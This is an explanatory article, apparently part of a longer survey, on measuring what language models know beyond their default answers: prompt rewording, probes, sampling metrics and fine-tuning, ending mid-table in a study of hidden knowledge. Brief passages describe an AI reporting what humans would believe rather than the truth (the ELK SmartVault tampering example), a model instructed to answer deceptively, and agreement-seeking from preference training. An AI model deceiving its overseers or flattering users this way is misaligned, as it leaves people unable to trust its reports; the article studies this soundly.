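# Eliciting latent knowledge from instruction-tuned language models: what better prompting recovers and what it misses

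## What it means for a model to know an answer it does not give

A language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time. Developers first train it to predict enormous amounts of writing, then train it further to follow requests and answer questions. The result is an instruction-tuned model, the kind behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. Such a model sometimes answers a question incorrectly even though another method can get the right answer out of it. Researchers call such information latent knowledge, and they use the term elicitation for any change to the prompt, sampling or training meant to bring it out.

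In an invented example, a user asks a model where the engineer of a small Yorkshire bridge was born, and the model answers "Leeds" when the right answer is Halifax. The user asks again, this time listing Leeds, Halifax, York and Hull, and the model picks Halifax. Perhaps the training text left some trace of the right town that the first question failed to bring up. Or perhaps the model guessed, since a random pick would be right a quarter of the time. One case can't show which explanation is correct. If the model picked the right town for 150 engineers out of 200, luck could not explain the result, but something in the lists might still be helping, such as wrong towns that are too obviously wrong.

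In this field, a model therefore "knows" an answer if some procedure recovers it from the model more often than the same procedure could without the model. Meeting this definition does not show whether the model believes the answer or is aware of it.

### How a model arrives at an answer

The model splits the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers, from a dozen to more than a hundred. Each layer updates a token's list using the tokens before it. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, gives the example of "bank", which starts with the same numbers in every sentence but ends with very different ones after "river" than after "deposited money". A token's list at a given layer is called its hidden state, or activation.

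From the last token's hidden state at the top layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $\tau$ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. Suppose "Leeds" has a logit of 3.0, "Halifax" has 2.6, and all other tokens have negligible probability. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 60% for "Leeds" and 40% for "Halifax"; at 0.5, they are 69% and 31%. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, which here is "Leeds". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so at temperature 1 it produces "Halifax" in about two answers out of five. The chosen token is added to the text, and the model repeats the process for the next token.

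A greedy answer shows the user which logit was largest, but not how close the second-largest was. On a yes-or-no question, the answer depends entirely on the margin, the gap between the two logits. Earlier layers also contain readable information. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) describes the logit lens, a technique that applies the final scoring step to a hidden state from an earlier layer. The resulting scores already resemble next-token predictions.

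Pretraining on text alone yields a base model, which treats a question as text to continue. Instruction tuning usually has two steps. Developers first train the base model on requests paired with good responses. Then human annotators rank several responses to the same request, a second network learns to predict the rankings, and further training makes the model more likely to produce responses that the second network predicts will rank highly. Both steps change the model's parameters and so, as Barolo stresses, its output probabilities.

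Tuning seems to leave facts mostly where the base model stored them. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, gave base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied hidden states from the true statement's run into the false one's, one position at a time, and recorded where the copy pushed the verdict toward "TRUE". The maps of these effects for the two versions correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. The direction in the hidden states that separates true from false statements also stayed much the same, while the direction associated with refusing harmful requests changed. Copying hidden states from the base model into the tuned one almost always worked, but copying from tuned to base often failed, which suggests that tuning adds new representations.

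*Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) summarises earlier findings that most changes in word choice after tuning are stylistic and that the knowledge comes from the untuned model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that the base model does not remain intact beneath this new style, because tuning updates the same parameters that encode the knowledge. These positions are compatible because training can leave a stored fact nearly unchanged and still change how likely the model is to output it.

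### Six levels of access

An investigator who suspects that a model holds more than it shows can go further in by degrees.

1. The default answer is what the model gives to a plain question, with no examples, hints or thinking. Everything else counts as a gain or loss against it.
2. A better prompt may reword the question, list the options, or place worked examples before it (few-shot prompting). The model's parameters stay as they are.
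3. Thinking is text that the model generates before its final answer. Each token gets only a fixed number of layers of computation, so an immediate answer has to come out of very few passes. Intermediate steps buy more of them.
4. Output probabilities show how the model scores answers that it did not give. The investigator reads the logits of the candidates or, where a provider hides these, samples many answers and counts.
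5. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that learns to read a property such as "this answer is correct" from hidden states. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results.
6. Fine-tuning trains the model itself a little further, on a small, chosen set of data.

The first three methods and repeated sampling are black-box methods, which need only inputs and outputs. A probe is a white-box method and needs the model's internals. Fine-tuning changes those internals, although some companies let customers do it without seeing them.

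*Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) trained a linear probe on the hidden states of Qwen3.8 27B and reached 66.7% on a three-way task about emphasis in speech. The probe found information, beyond the identity of the word, that the same model did not report when prompted. The comparison isn't quite like for like, as the paper explains, because a prompted model has to make use of its examples by itself, whereas the probe's training data train only the probe.

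### Two ways of keeping score

A score's AUC is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose a probe gives three correct answers 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two wrong answers 0.7 and 0.3. The correct answer scores higher in four of the six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, so the AUC is 4/6, or about 0.67. Subtracting 0.5 from every score leaves the AUC unchanged, but a rule that accepts anything above 0.5 would then reject all five answers. A score can therefore rank answers well and still give useless verdicts at a fixed threshold. One formal measure of "hidden knowledge" builds on pairwise comparisons of this kind.

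Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by generating a larger number of samples, $n$, counting the correct ones, $c$, and working out how often a random handful of $k$ would miss them all:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If two of ten samples are correct, pass@1 is 0.2. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten, and 56 of those sets contain no correct sample, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. On the 164 programming problems that Chen and colleagues wrote, their model Codex solved 28.8% with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred.

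A high pass@k shows that sampling can produce the right answer, but not that anyone could identify it among the samples, because the measure assumes a perfect judge who picks the best one. Chen and colleagues measured this gap with a further-trained version of Codex. A hundred samples contained a working program for 77.5% of the problems, but choosing the sample to which the model gave the highest average log-probability solved only 44.5%, compared with 37.7% when the model generated a single sample.

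Large values of $k$ also give credit for lucky guesses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which 50 of 200 samples are correct and pass@10 is about 0.94. Blind guessing on a four-option question would score about the same. This hardly matters for programs, since guessing rarely produces working code, but it does matter for town names. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore counts a task as within a model's reliable ability only if the probability of success is above a fixed threshold.

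### What a failed prompt shows

A model that answers a question wrongly by default and under ten rewordings may still know the answer. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, note that people have drawn latent capabilities out of models long after release. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, argue more generally that a latent capability may be indistinguishable from an absent one if we compare only demonstrated behaviour. A long and varied run of failures makes it less likely that the model knows the answer but can't rule it out.

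### When the method supplies the answer

A correct answer can also mislead. In the bridge example, the second question included the word "Halifax", so the model only had to recognise it. Recognition is still evidence of knowledge, but weaker evidence than recall. "Wasn't it Halifax?" would be a much worse question, because training on human preferences also rewards agreement with the user. To check for this, an evaluator can also ask "Wasn't it Hull?" and give the model no credit if it agrees both times.

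With fine-tuning the worry is that the extra training taught the answer. Donoway and colleagues propose to measure how much information the training put in. Go through the training examples in order and, before the model trains on each one, record its loss $\ell$ on the correct label, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that label. Add these up over $n$ examples, then subtract what the finished model would score on $n$ fresh ones:

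$$\text{EDL} = (\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_n) - n\,\bar{\ell}_{\text{new}}$$

EDL stands for excess description length, $\ell_1$ is the loss on the first example, $\ell_2$ the loss on the second and so on, and $\bar{\ell}_{\text{new}}$ is the finished model's average loss on new data. Suppose a model is trained on 100 yes-or-no questions, where a coin-flip guess has a loss of 1 bit, and the finished model averages 0.1 bits. If the loss drops from 1 to 0.1 right after the first example, the EDL is 0.9 bits. If it averages 0.55 over the first fifty examples and then settles at 0.1, the EDL is 22.5 bits. The smaller EDL suggests that the model already had the knowledge and training mainly brought it out, while the larger one suggests that the model had to learn from the examples.

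Experiments partly support this. *Bits That Count* tested the measure on several model families and found that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching, sometimes only a single example. According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. However, needing few bits does not prove that the model already had the ability. Donoway and colleagues themselves use toy models to show that one example can remove many bits of uncertainty about an underlying rule, and that learning the answer format causes its own early drop.

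For plain facts, a simpler safeguard is to test on facts that are not in the training data. Training on the birthplaces of 500 engineers can make a model favour common towns, but it can't teach the model where a 501st engineer was born.

A flexible probe trained on many labels may learn a task even when the hidden states do little to solve it. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a way to measure this. They trained probes on hidden states from ELMo, an early language model, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. They then built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeping it the same at each occurrence, so "cat" might be tagged as an adverb everywhere. Because the tags are random, a probe can do the control task correctly only by memorising each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy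 on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The two are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but their selectivities (the real score minus the random score) are 4.5 and 26.0 points, which is a good argument for linear probes. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its score on the real tags by 0.1 points and its score on the random tags to 80.6%.

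*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has a single tag in the control, which makes the control an unnatural task best solved by pure memorisation. The prompt-based probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74% on random tags, making it the least selective of the probes compared, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out a limit that is more serious for latent knowledge. Random tags test memory for words, and it is less clear how to build an equivalent control for a property of a whole sentence, such as the truth of an answer.

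Researchers have to design such controls case by case. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's thinking lead to the right answer when copied into a run without thinking. Early states in the chain succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by using position alone. To account for this, one of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

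### Information the model may not use

Belinkov's larger warning is that even when a probe passes its controls, the model may not use the information the probe reads. Researchers train the probe on the hidden states of an already trained model, and nothing in that procedure links the probe's success to the model's predictions. They can test for a link by removing or altering the information and checking whether the output changes. Belinkov's review found that early results from such tests were mixed. One experiment improved a model's grammar by using a probe to adjust its hidden states, while another removed decodable properties and found that performance need not suffer much.

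Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran a finer test on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a hidden state into thousands of separate features, to compare the features that an existing truth probe weights most with those the model's True/False margin is most sensitive to. Only about 12% overlapped. Deleting features important to both flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many features they deleted. Deleting features important only to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. The flips didn't make the model honest, since in a run of 800 statements, 86 answers went from True to False and 4 went from False to True.

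*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports a similar result for Minerva-7B. A probe separated true from false with an accuracy of 0.77, yet deleting the probe's direction restored the true answer in none of 25 prompts where the model had suppressed it. Deleting the direction of the false answer's own token restored it in 11. However, the probe reached 0.77 about a third of the way up the layers, and the deletions were made in a later band where its accuracy was 0.61, which may explain part of the failure. The way researchers fit their probes may also contribute. In the toy transformer of *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), ordinary least-squares probes decoded the target well but failed under intervention, whereas probes with a penalty on large weights, chosen by how well interventions worked, mostly passed.

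A probe with good controls can establish that information is present in a model. Showing that the model could have put that information into an answer requires an intervention or a prompt that elicits it.

### Where the phrase comes from

The field takes its name from a more ambitious problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, uses as its main example the SmartVault, an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what the security camera will show after each possible plan and carries out a plan whose footage looks good to people. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, also yields good footage. To predict that footage correctly, the system must represent the swap or the tampering in some form.

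Christiano and colleagues imagine adding a reporter, a component that answers questions using the predictor's internal computation. Developers train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answers. This training could produce either of two reporters. The "direct translator" puts what the predictor has computed into human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. Both give the same answers on the training scenes, so training does not favour the translator. If the people labelling the scenes make mistakes, the simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces those mistakes. A blog post, Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, retells the problem with a chatbot that calculates what its questioner is most likely to believe and answers yes when asked whether it is now completely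 honest.

The report looks for a training method that would work even in the worst case, for questions that no human can check. The experimental work that grew out of it is narrower. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses the phrase for tests on existing language models. In such tests, researchers normally have the answer key, so they can look up the birthplace and count how often each method recovers it. Part of the original difficulty remains. A probe trained on statements labelled by people may read from the hidden states either what is true or what people would call true, and these differ only on questions that people get wrong.

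## Rewording the question: fill-in-the-blank facts and judgements about sentences

The problem is older than instruction tuning. BERT, one of the leading language models in 2019, had learned to fill in words hidden from a text, so researchers couldn't simply ask it a question.

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, used fill-in-the-blank sentences to test which facts a language model knows. They treated each fact as a subject, a relation and an answer, such as "Dante", "born in" and "Florence". They wrote one sentence template for each relation, which in this example gives "Dante was born in ___". They counted a model as knowing a fact if it ranked the right word above every other word in a list of about 21,000.

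The largest part of the test has 34,039 facts from Wikidata, a public database, covering 41 relations. BERT-large got 32.3% of them right and the smaller BERT-base 31.1%. Always giving a relation's most common answer would score 22.0%, so a good part of that success could be guesswork. The right word was among BERT-large's ten best candidates for around 60% of the facts, so it was often close to the top even when it wasn't first. For example, when asked for the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, the model gave Rome and the correct answer, Florence, about 17% each, with Rome just ahead.

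Petroni and colleagues saw that another sentence would have worked better for some relations and worse for others. They concluded that their scores were a lower bound on what the models know. Write $K$ for the set of facts that a model holds and $S_t$ for the facts that it gets right with prompt $t$. If every right answer comes from the model's own knowledge, then

$$|K| \ge |S_t| \quad \text{for every prompt } t$$

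A clumsy prompt makes $S_t$ smaller without changing $K$, so trying more prompts can raise the bound, but failures cannot lower it. This argument holds only if the condition above is true.

### Searching for better wordings

In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tried to raise the bound automatically. One of their examples is DirectX, which Microsoft makes. Given "DirectX is developed by ___", BERT ranked Intel first with a probability of 35% and Microsoft second with 11%. Given "___ released the DirectX", it ranked Microsoft first with 17%.

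They found candidate wordings by searching Wikipedia for sentences that contain both the subject and the answer of a known fact, and keeping the words that connect them. They got more candidates by translating existing prompts into German and back to produce paraphrases. They then either picked the wording that did best on a separate set of facts or combined many wordings in a weighted average, with weights learned from that set.

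| Facts answered correctly (%) | Hand-written prompt | Best single prompt per relation | Weighted mix of prompts | At least one prompt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 31.1 | 34.1 | 39.6 | 52.6 |
| BERT-large | 32.3 | 39.4 | 43.9 | 56.1 |

Some of the individual gains are surprisingly large. Replacing "x is affiliated with the y religion" with "x who converted to y" raised accuracy on people's religions by 60 points, and changing "plays in" to "plays at" raised accuracy on sports positions by 23 points.

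The last column needs some caution because, like pass@k, it assumes a judge who already has the answer key, and it also counts lucky guesses. If one wording makes the model lean towards "French" and another towards "English", the two together get credit for every speaker of either language. The weighted mix may have the same problem. When Jiang and colleagues gave each distinct answer equal weight, so that common answers no longer dominated, BERT-base's gain from the mix shrank from 8.5 points to 3.8.

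### Prompts that learn the facts

Next came prompts that didn't have to make sense. *AutoPrompt* (2020) searched for the words that made the right answers most probable, using the model's gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. For citizenship, it found "x m³ badminton pieces internationally representing ___". Prompts of this sort brought BERT-base to 42.2%. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, introduced OptiPrompt, which feeds the model lists of numbers in place of words and adjusts those numbers by training on several hundred facts per relation. It reached 48.6%.

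BERT-base's score had risen from 31.1% to 48.6% with no change to its parameters. Zhong and colleagues then asked whether the model really held that many more facts than previously thought.

All these methods were tested on facts that were not in the training data, but a prompt can still encode which answers are common and what kinds of names go with them. Zhong and colleagues measured how well such patterns predict the answers without any language model. Always giving the most common answer in the training facts scored 17.3% on the test. A simple word-counting classifier that also used the words in the subject's name scored 24.6%. It scored 62.0% on manufacturers because it could learn that a Chevrolet Impala comes from Chevrolet.

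To test whether prompts exploit such patterns, they optimised prompts for a version of BERT with all its parameters set to random values. This network had not been trained on any text, so it held no facts. OptiPrompt still got 19.9% of answers right, compared with 50.8% for the real BERT-base in the same comparison. In nearly all of these successes, the prompt made the random network give the relation's most common answer.

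AutoPrompt's prompts made the real BERT give the most common answer more than 95% of the time for six relations, even though AutoPrompt scored zero on the random network. One string of words ending in "consecrated" made BERT name "bishop" as the position of every person in the test. A readable prompt from Jiang and colleagues also skewed BERT's answers. They changed "x has the position of ___" to "x has the position of a ___", which raised BERT's rate of answering "bishop" from 9.5% to 50.9%, compared with a true rate of 27.3%.

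Zhong and colleagues split the test into easy and hard facts. They called a fact easy if the word-counting classifier, or a BERT with some or all of its parameters randomised and then trained on the facts, could predict it. That left 23,493 hard facts. Subtracting 19.9 from 50.8 would not isolate knowledge, because a model's knowledge may well include facts that are also easy to guess.

| BERT-base accuracy (%) | Easy facts | Hard facts |
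|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| Jiang and colleagues, single prompts | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

On the hard facts, AutoPrompt's advantage over the hand-written sentences almost disappears, but OptiPrompt still leads them by 8.7 points. BERT therefore probably contained some of the facts OptiPrompt recovered already. Zhong and colleagues caution that subtler patterns could still make some hard facts predictable. Two years later, the survey *Give Me the Facts!* (2023) still listed it as unclear whether optimised prompts add new knowledge to the models being tested.

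### Examples in place of a question

Wording that hasn't been optimised can also leak information about the answer. Jiang and colleagues had found that "x is elected y" works better than "x has the position of y". Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs* that "elected" rules out professors and favours presidents. They avoid this by removing the wording altogether. They give the model only pairs of subjects and answers, followed by a new subject, as in "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein", and it must infer from the pattern that a birth year comes next.

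One or two example pairs may not be enough. After one example, Llama2-7B continued "Peter Grünberg" with 2007, the year he won the Nobel Prize. After four, it gave 1939, his birth year. Wu and colleagues settled on 50 examples. They compared the probability of the correct answer with those of 99 wrong answers from the same relation, so random guessing would score 1%. For answers of several tokens, they multiplied the tokens' probabilities.

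Across 12 relations and four models, this method averaged 78%, against 71% for hand-written prompts and 50% for prompts mined from Wikipedia. The comparison favours this method, because the prompts came from the collection built for BERT and included no examples. For one relation, the original broadcaster of a programme, Wu and colleagues put the prompts' wording back between the paired names while keeping the number of examples equal, and the wording made little difference. The gain seems to come more from having many examples than from dropping the words.

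An optimised prompt can teach a model the answers, and 50 examples might do the same. The random-network control can't test for this, because a random network can't follow a pattern in the first place. Invented people provide a better check. Wu and colleagues listed 200 Nobel laureates with their birth years and replaced 40 of them with invented names and years. Mistral-7B gave the real years an average probability of about 0.85 and the invented ones almost zero, so at least for birth years the examples alone don't supply the answer. False years for real laureates did more harm, and also worsened the predictions for laureates listed near them. Results for other relations seem less reliable. Average accuracy was 99.2% on publication dates and 66.9% on dates of birth. Some clue in the titles or answer options seems a likelier explanation than models remembering publication dates so much better.

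The same input works for any model, so Wu and colleagues could test 49 models on 20,000 facts covering 50 relations. Fourteen of the models had been trained further, mostly to follow instructions. The tuned version scored lower than its base model in 12 of the 13 pairs for which they list both scores. Llama2-70B fell from 84.6% to 73.9% and Gemma-7B from 74.9% to 51.1%, though Llama-7B lost less than a percentage point and one version of Mixtral gained slightly.

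Their results don't establish their conclusion that instruction tuning reduces latent knowledge. The method gives only a lower bound on that knowledge, which can fall while the knowledge itself stays the same. A bare list of names and years also suits a base model, which is trained to continue text, better than a tuned model, which is trained to respond to requests. Du and colleagues found that tuning leaves facts largely where the base model stored them, which also suggests that the knowledge may remain. Establishing a real loss would require showing that the tuned models also fail on these facts when asked in their own chat format, preferably after a little training on similar facts.

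### Asking for a judgement, or reading the probabilities

Linguists ran into a similar problem when they began asking chatbots whether sentences were grammatical. Some took the poor answers as evidence that language models lack basic knowledge of language. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, objected that such a question tests both whether the model can distinguish good sentences from bad ones and whether it can report that distinction when asked. They call the second ability metalinguistic judgement. The alternative is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to a good sentence and a bad one, without asking it for a judgement.

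A pair of sentences from Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, shows how the two methods differ. "The nanny tutored the boy" describes a likelier event than "The boy tutored the nanny". The direct method adds up the log probability of each word given the words before it:

$$\log P(w_1 \dots w_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

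With invented numbers, and one token per word, the sums might look like this:

| First word | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The −2.0 | nanny −9.5 | tutored −8.0 | the −1.2 | boy −3.4 | −24.1 |
| The −2.0 | boy −6.0 | tutored −9.5 | the −1.2 | nanny −8.6 | −27.3 |

The first sentence scores 3.2 higher, which makes it about 25 times as probable, so the model passes. "Nanny" is a rarer word than "boy", but both sentences contain both words, so the rarity mostly cancels out. This is why researchers use sentence pairs that differ as little as possible.

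The experimenter asks for a judgement by numbering the two sentences, asking which is more plausible and telling the model to reply with 1 or 2. Only the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" count. The model has to connect each digit with its sentence and apply the word "plausible" to the sentences. If it gives the wrong digit a slightly higher probability, it fails, whatever probabilities it gives the sentences themselves.

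Hu and Levy compared the methods on six models, from an 80-million-parameter Flan-T5 to OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The test material included 735 sentence pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Reading the probabilities nearly always worked best, and the further a question was from plain next-word prediction, the less its answers agreed with the probabilities. Models that scored above chance did better when the question showed both sentences side by side. Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure on a question is not conclusive evidence that the knowledge is missing. However, they tried only three styles of question and gave the models no worked examples. They could not include ChatGPT or GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide the token probabilities.

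Kauf and colleagues ran the comparison on base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 billion parameters each: Mistral, Falcon and MPT. These are Mistral's results on pairs like the nanny and the boy, where the people simply swap roles:

| Method | Chance (%) | Base (%) | Instruction-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence probabilities | 50 | 82 | 73 |
| Which of the two is more plausible? | 50 | 63 | 84 |
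| Is it plausible? (with a definition) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Rate it from 1 to 7 | 50 | 46 | 61 |
| Is it plausible? (no definition) | 25 | 14 | 46 |

In the last row chance is 25% because the model has to say yes to one sentence and no to the other. The base model's 14% is what one would expect if it gave most pairs the same answer twice, which can happen even when it leans towards "yes" more strongly for the better sentence. (Worked examples can help by shifting the point at which "no" turns into "yes", a matter for the section on decision thresholds.)

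In the second row, the tuned Mistral's answers to the right question were more accurate than its own sentence probabilities and slightly more accurate than the base model's. This is evidence against treating probabilities as the true measure of what a model knows. But the right question is hard to find. Falcon and MPT stayed at chance with every prompt, including the one that worked for Mistral, although the probabilities from their tuned versions picked the right sentence 74% and 71% of the time, compared with 95% for people.

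Tuning itself had little effect on the probabilities. Across three sets of sentences and three models, the score changed by more than three points only on the role-swap pairs, where Mistral's fell by nine points and Falcon's by five. These changes were much smaller than most of the drops Wu and colleagues found, though the two studies measure different kinds of knowledge.

When a test compares probabilities, the result also depends on whether they are compared for one word or the whole sentence. "The girl had a little beak" is odd alone but fine after a sentence about a girl who dressed up as a canary. When Kauf and colleagues measured only "beak" and the corresponding words in other sentences, the models gave the word a higher probability after the helpful sentence than after an irrelevant one in 90 to 99% of cases. For the whole sentence, the figure dropped to between 76 and 84%, because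 the models quickly adjusted to the surprising word and the words after it were then likely in either context.

### What has held up on newer models

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) is the closest recent repetition of this comparison between sentence probabilities and answers to questions. It uses a wider range of questions, including one that asks the model which sentence it would be more likely to produce. Its models answered sensibly, so the plain failures of Falcon and MPT are no longer typical. The paper's negative conclusion is about introspection. A model can judge sentences well even if its answers are not reports of its own probabilities.

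*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) points out that training rewards a model for predicting likely text, so a higher probability may mean only that a sentence is likelier, whether or not the model distinguishes grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Minimal pairs reduce this problem but can't remove it. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) suggests that hidden states may encode grammaticality separately from probability. If so, Hu and Levy's direct measurement of probabilities is also a lower bound on what the model knows about grammaticality, and the next thing to try is a probe.

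Sensitivity to wording also persists, at least in multiple-choice tests. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found that rewording only the wrong options in a set of school science questions lowered the accuracy of models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters by about 12 to 13%, and it reports that frontier models are sensitive as well. Without worked examples, the smaller models even failed some multiple-choice questions that they had answered correctly when given no options. Wording may matter less for plain factual questions, since a test of 13 recent models, discussed later in connection with thinking, found no significant difference between phrasings.

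## Facts that never appear in a thousand sampled answers

Rewording a question can bring out an answer that the first wording missed, but it can't show whether a model also holds answers that it would hardly ever give under any of the wordings tried. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such answers. They kept each question fixed, had a model answer it 1,000 times, and compared how well several methods told the right answers from the wrong ones. Three used only the model's output probabilities, and one used its hidden states.

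### Knowledge as a ranking

A question usually has many plausible answers. A few are right, since "NYC" and "New York City" both count, and the rest are wrong. A scoring method $S$ uses the model to give each answer a number. Gekhman and colleagues pair every right answer $a$ with every wrong answer $\tilde a$ and define knowledge, $K$, as the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

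$$K(S) = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

Here $q$ is the question, and a tie counts as a failure. The full definition also averages over all the ways of phrasing the question. $K$ is in effect an AUC computed within a single question, so random scores would average 0.5. Unlike the usual AUC, it compares only answers to the same question, so a method can't score higher by detecting which questions are hard.

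The strict version, $K^*$, is 1 if $K = 1$ and 0 otherwise. It is hard to satisfy. If a right answer had an independent 90% chance of beating each wrong one, it would beat twenty of them only 12% of the time.

A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal scorer $T$, which may use hidden states, gets a higher average $K$ than every external scorer, which may use only output probabilities:

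$$\bar K(T) > \max_{S \,\in\, \text{external}} \bar K(S) + \Delta$$

The margin $\Delta$ rules out differences small enough to be noise. One good internal scorer is enough for the left side, but the right side covers every possible way of using the model's outputs, including prompts nobody has written yet. Any experiment can test only a few of these methods, so it may overstate the gap by leaving out a good one. It may also understate the gap by using a poor probe.

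### Three external scorers and a probe

The simplest external scorer is the probability that the model would generate the answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Long answers have more factors below 1 and so tend to score lower. The length-normalised version corrects for this by taking the $n$th root for an answer of $n$ tokens:

$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_{<i}), \qquad P_{\text{norm}}(a \mid q) = P(a \mid q)^{1/n}$$

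The third scorer, P(True), has the model verify an answer. The prompt contains the question and one proposed answer, and tells the model to reply "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect. The score is the probability of "A" when only those two letters are allowed. Gekhman and colleagues also tried asking for numerical ratings, which did poorly.

Their internal scorer is a linear probe. It takes the model's hidden state after the question and a candidate answer, and outputs a probability that the answer is correct. They trained a probe at every layer and kept the one that did best on a separate set of questions.

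A probe trained on right and wrong answers might learn the facts themselves, so its 2,000 training questions came from a different part of the dataset, and overlaps with the people and things in the test were removed. Ordinary classifiers were also trained on the text of the same questions and answers, without the model's hidden states. One, using weighted word counts, scored 95.6% on its training data but 50.5% on the test, where guessing would score 50%. The probe scored 64.0% on the test. The training facts therefore didn't help on the test, and neither did favouring common names.

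The probe might also learn to detect whether the model knows the answer to a question, which would not help it choose between two answers. To prevent this, Gekhman and colleagues trained it only on questions that the model answered correctly by greedy decoding. For each question, they used that correct answer and a wrong one, which they got by sampling at a high temperature until the model made a mistake. Earlier work on truthfulness often used invented falsehoods instead, and *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis et al., 2025) criticises it for relying on unrealistic synthetic data.

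### Four kinds of question

The questions ask who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, and who wrote a book. Gekhman and colleagues chose these relations because each question has a single clear answer among a huge number of possible ones. They tested three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on about 1,700 test questions each.

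For each question, the researchers generated one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at a temperature of 1. No sample matched the database's answer for 64% of questions, so they added it in those cases. Another language model, Qwen2.5 14B, then judged whether each distinct answer was correct. Exact matching would have found only 19 to 40% of the correct answers, depending on the relation. Based on a human check of 1,080 judgements, the model's estimated accuracy was above 99%.

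One of the questions put to Gemma was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are the scores for the six candidates:

| Answer | Probability | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
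| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs:

| Does the right answer score higher? | Probability | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo against BMW | no | no | no | yes |
| Volvo against BMW Group | yes | no | no | yes |
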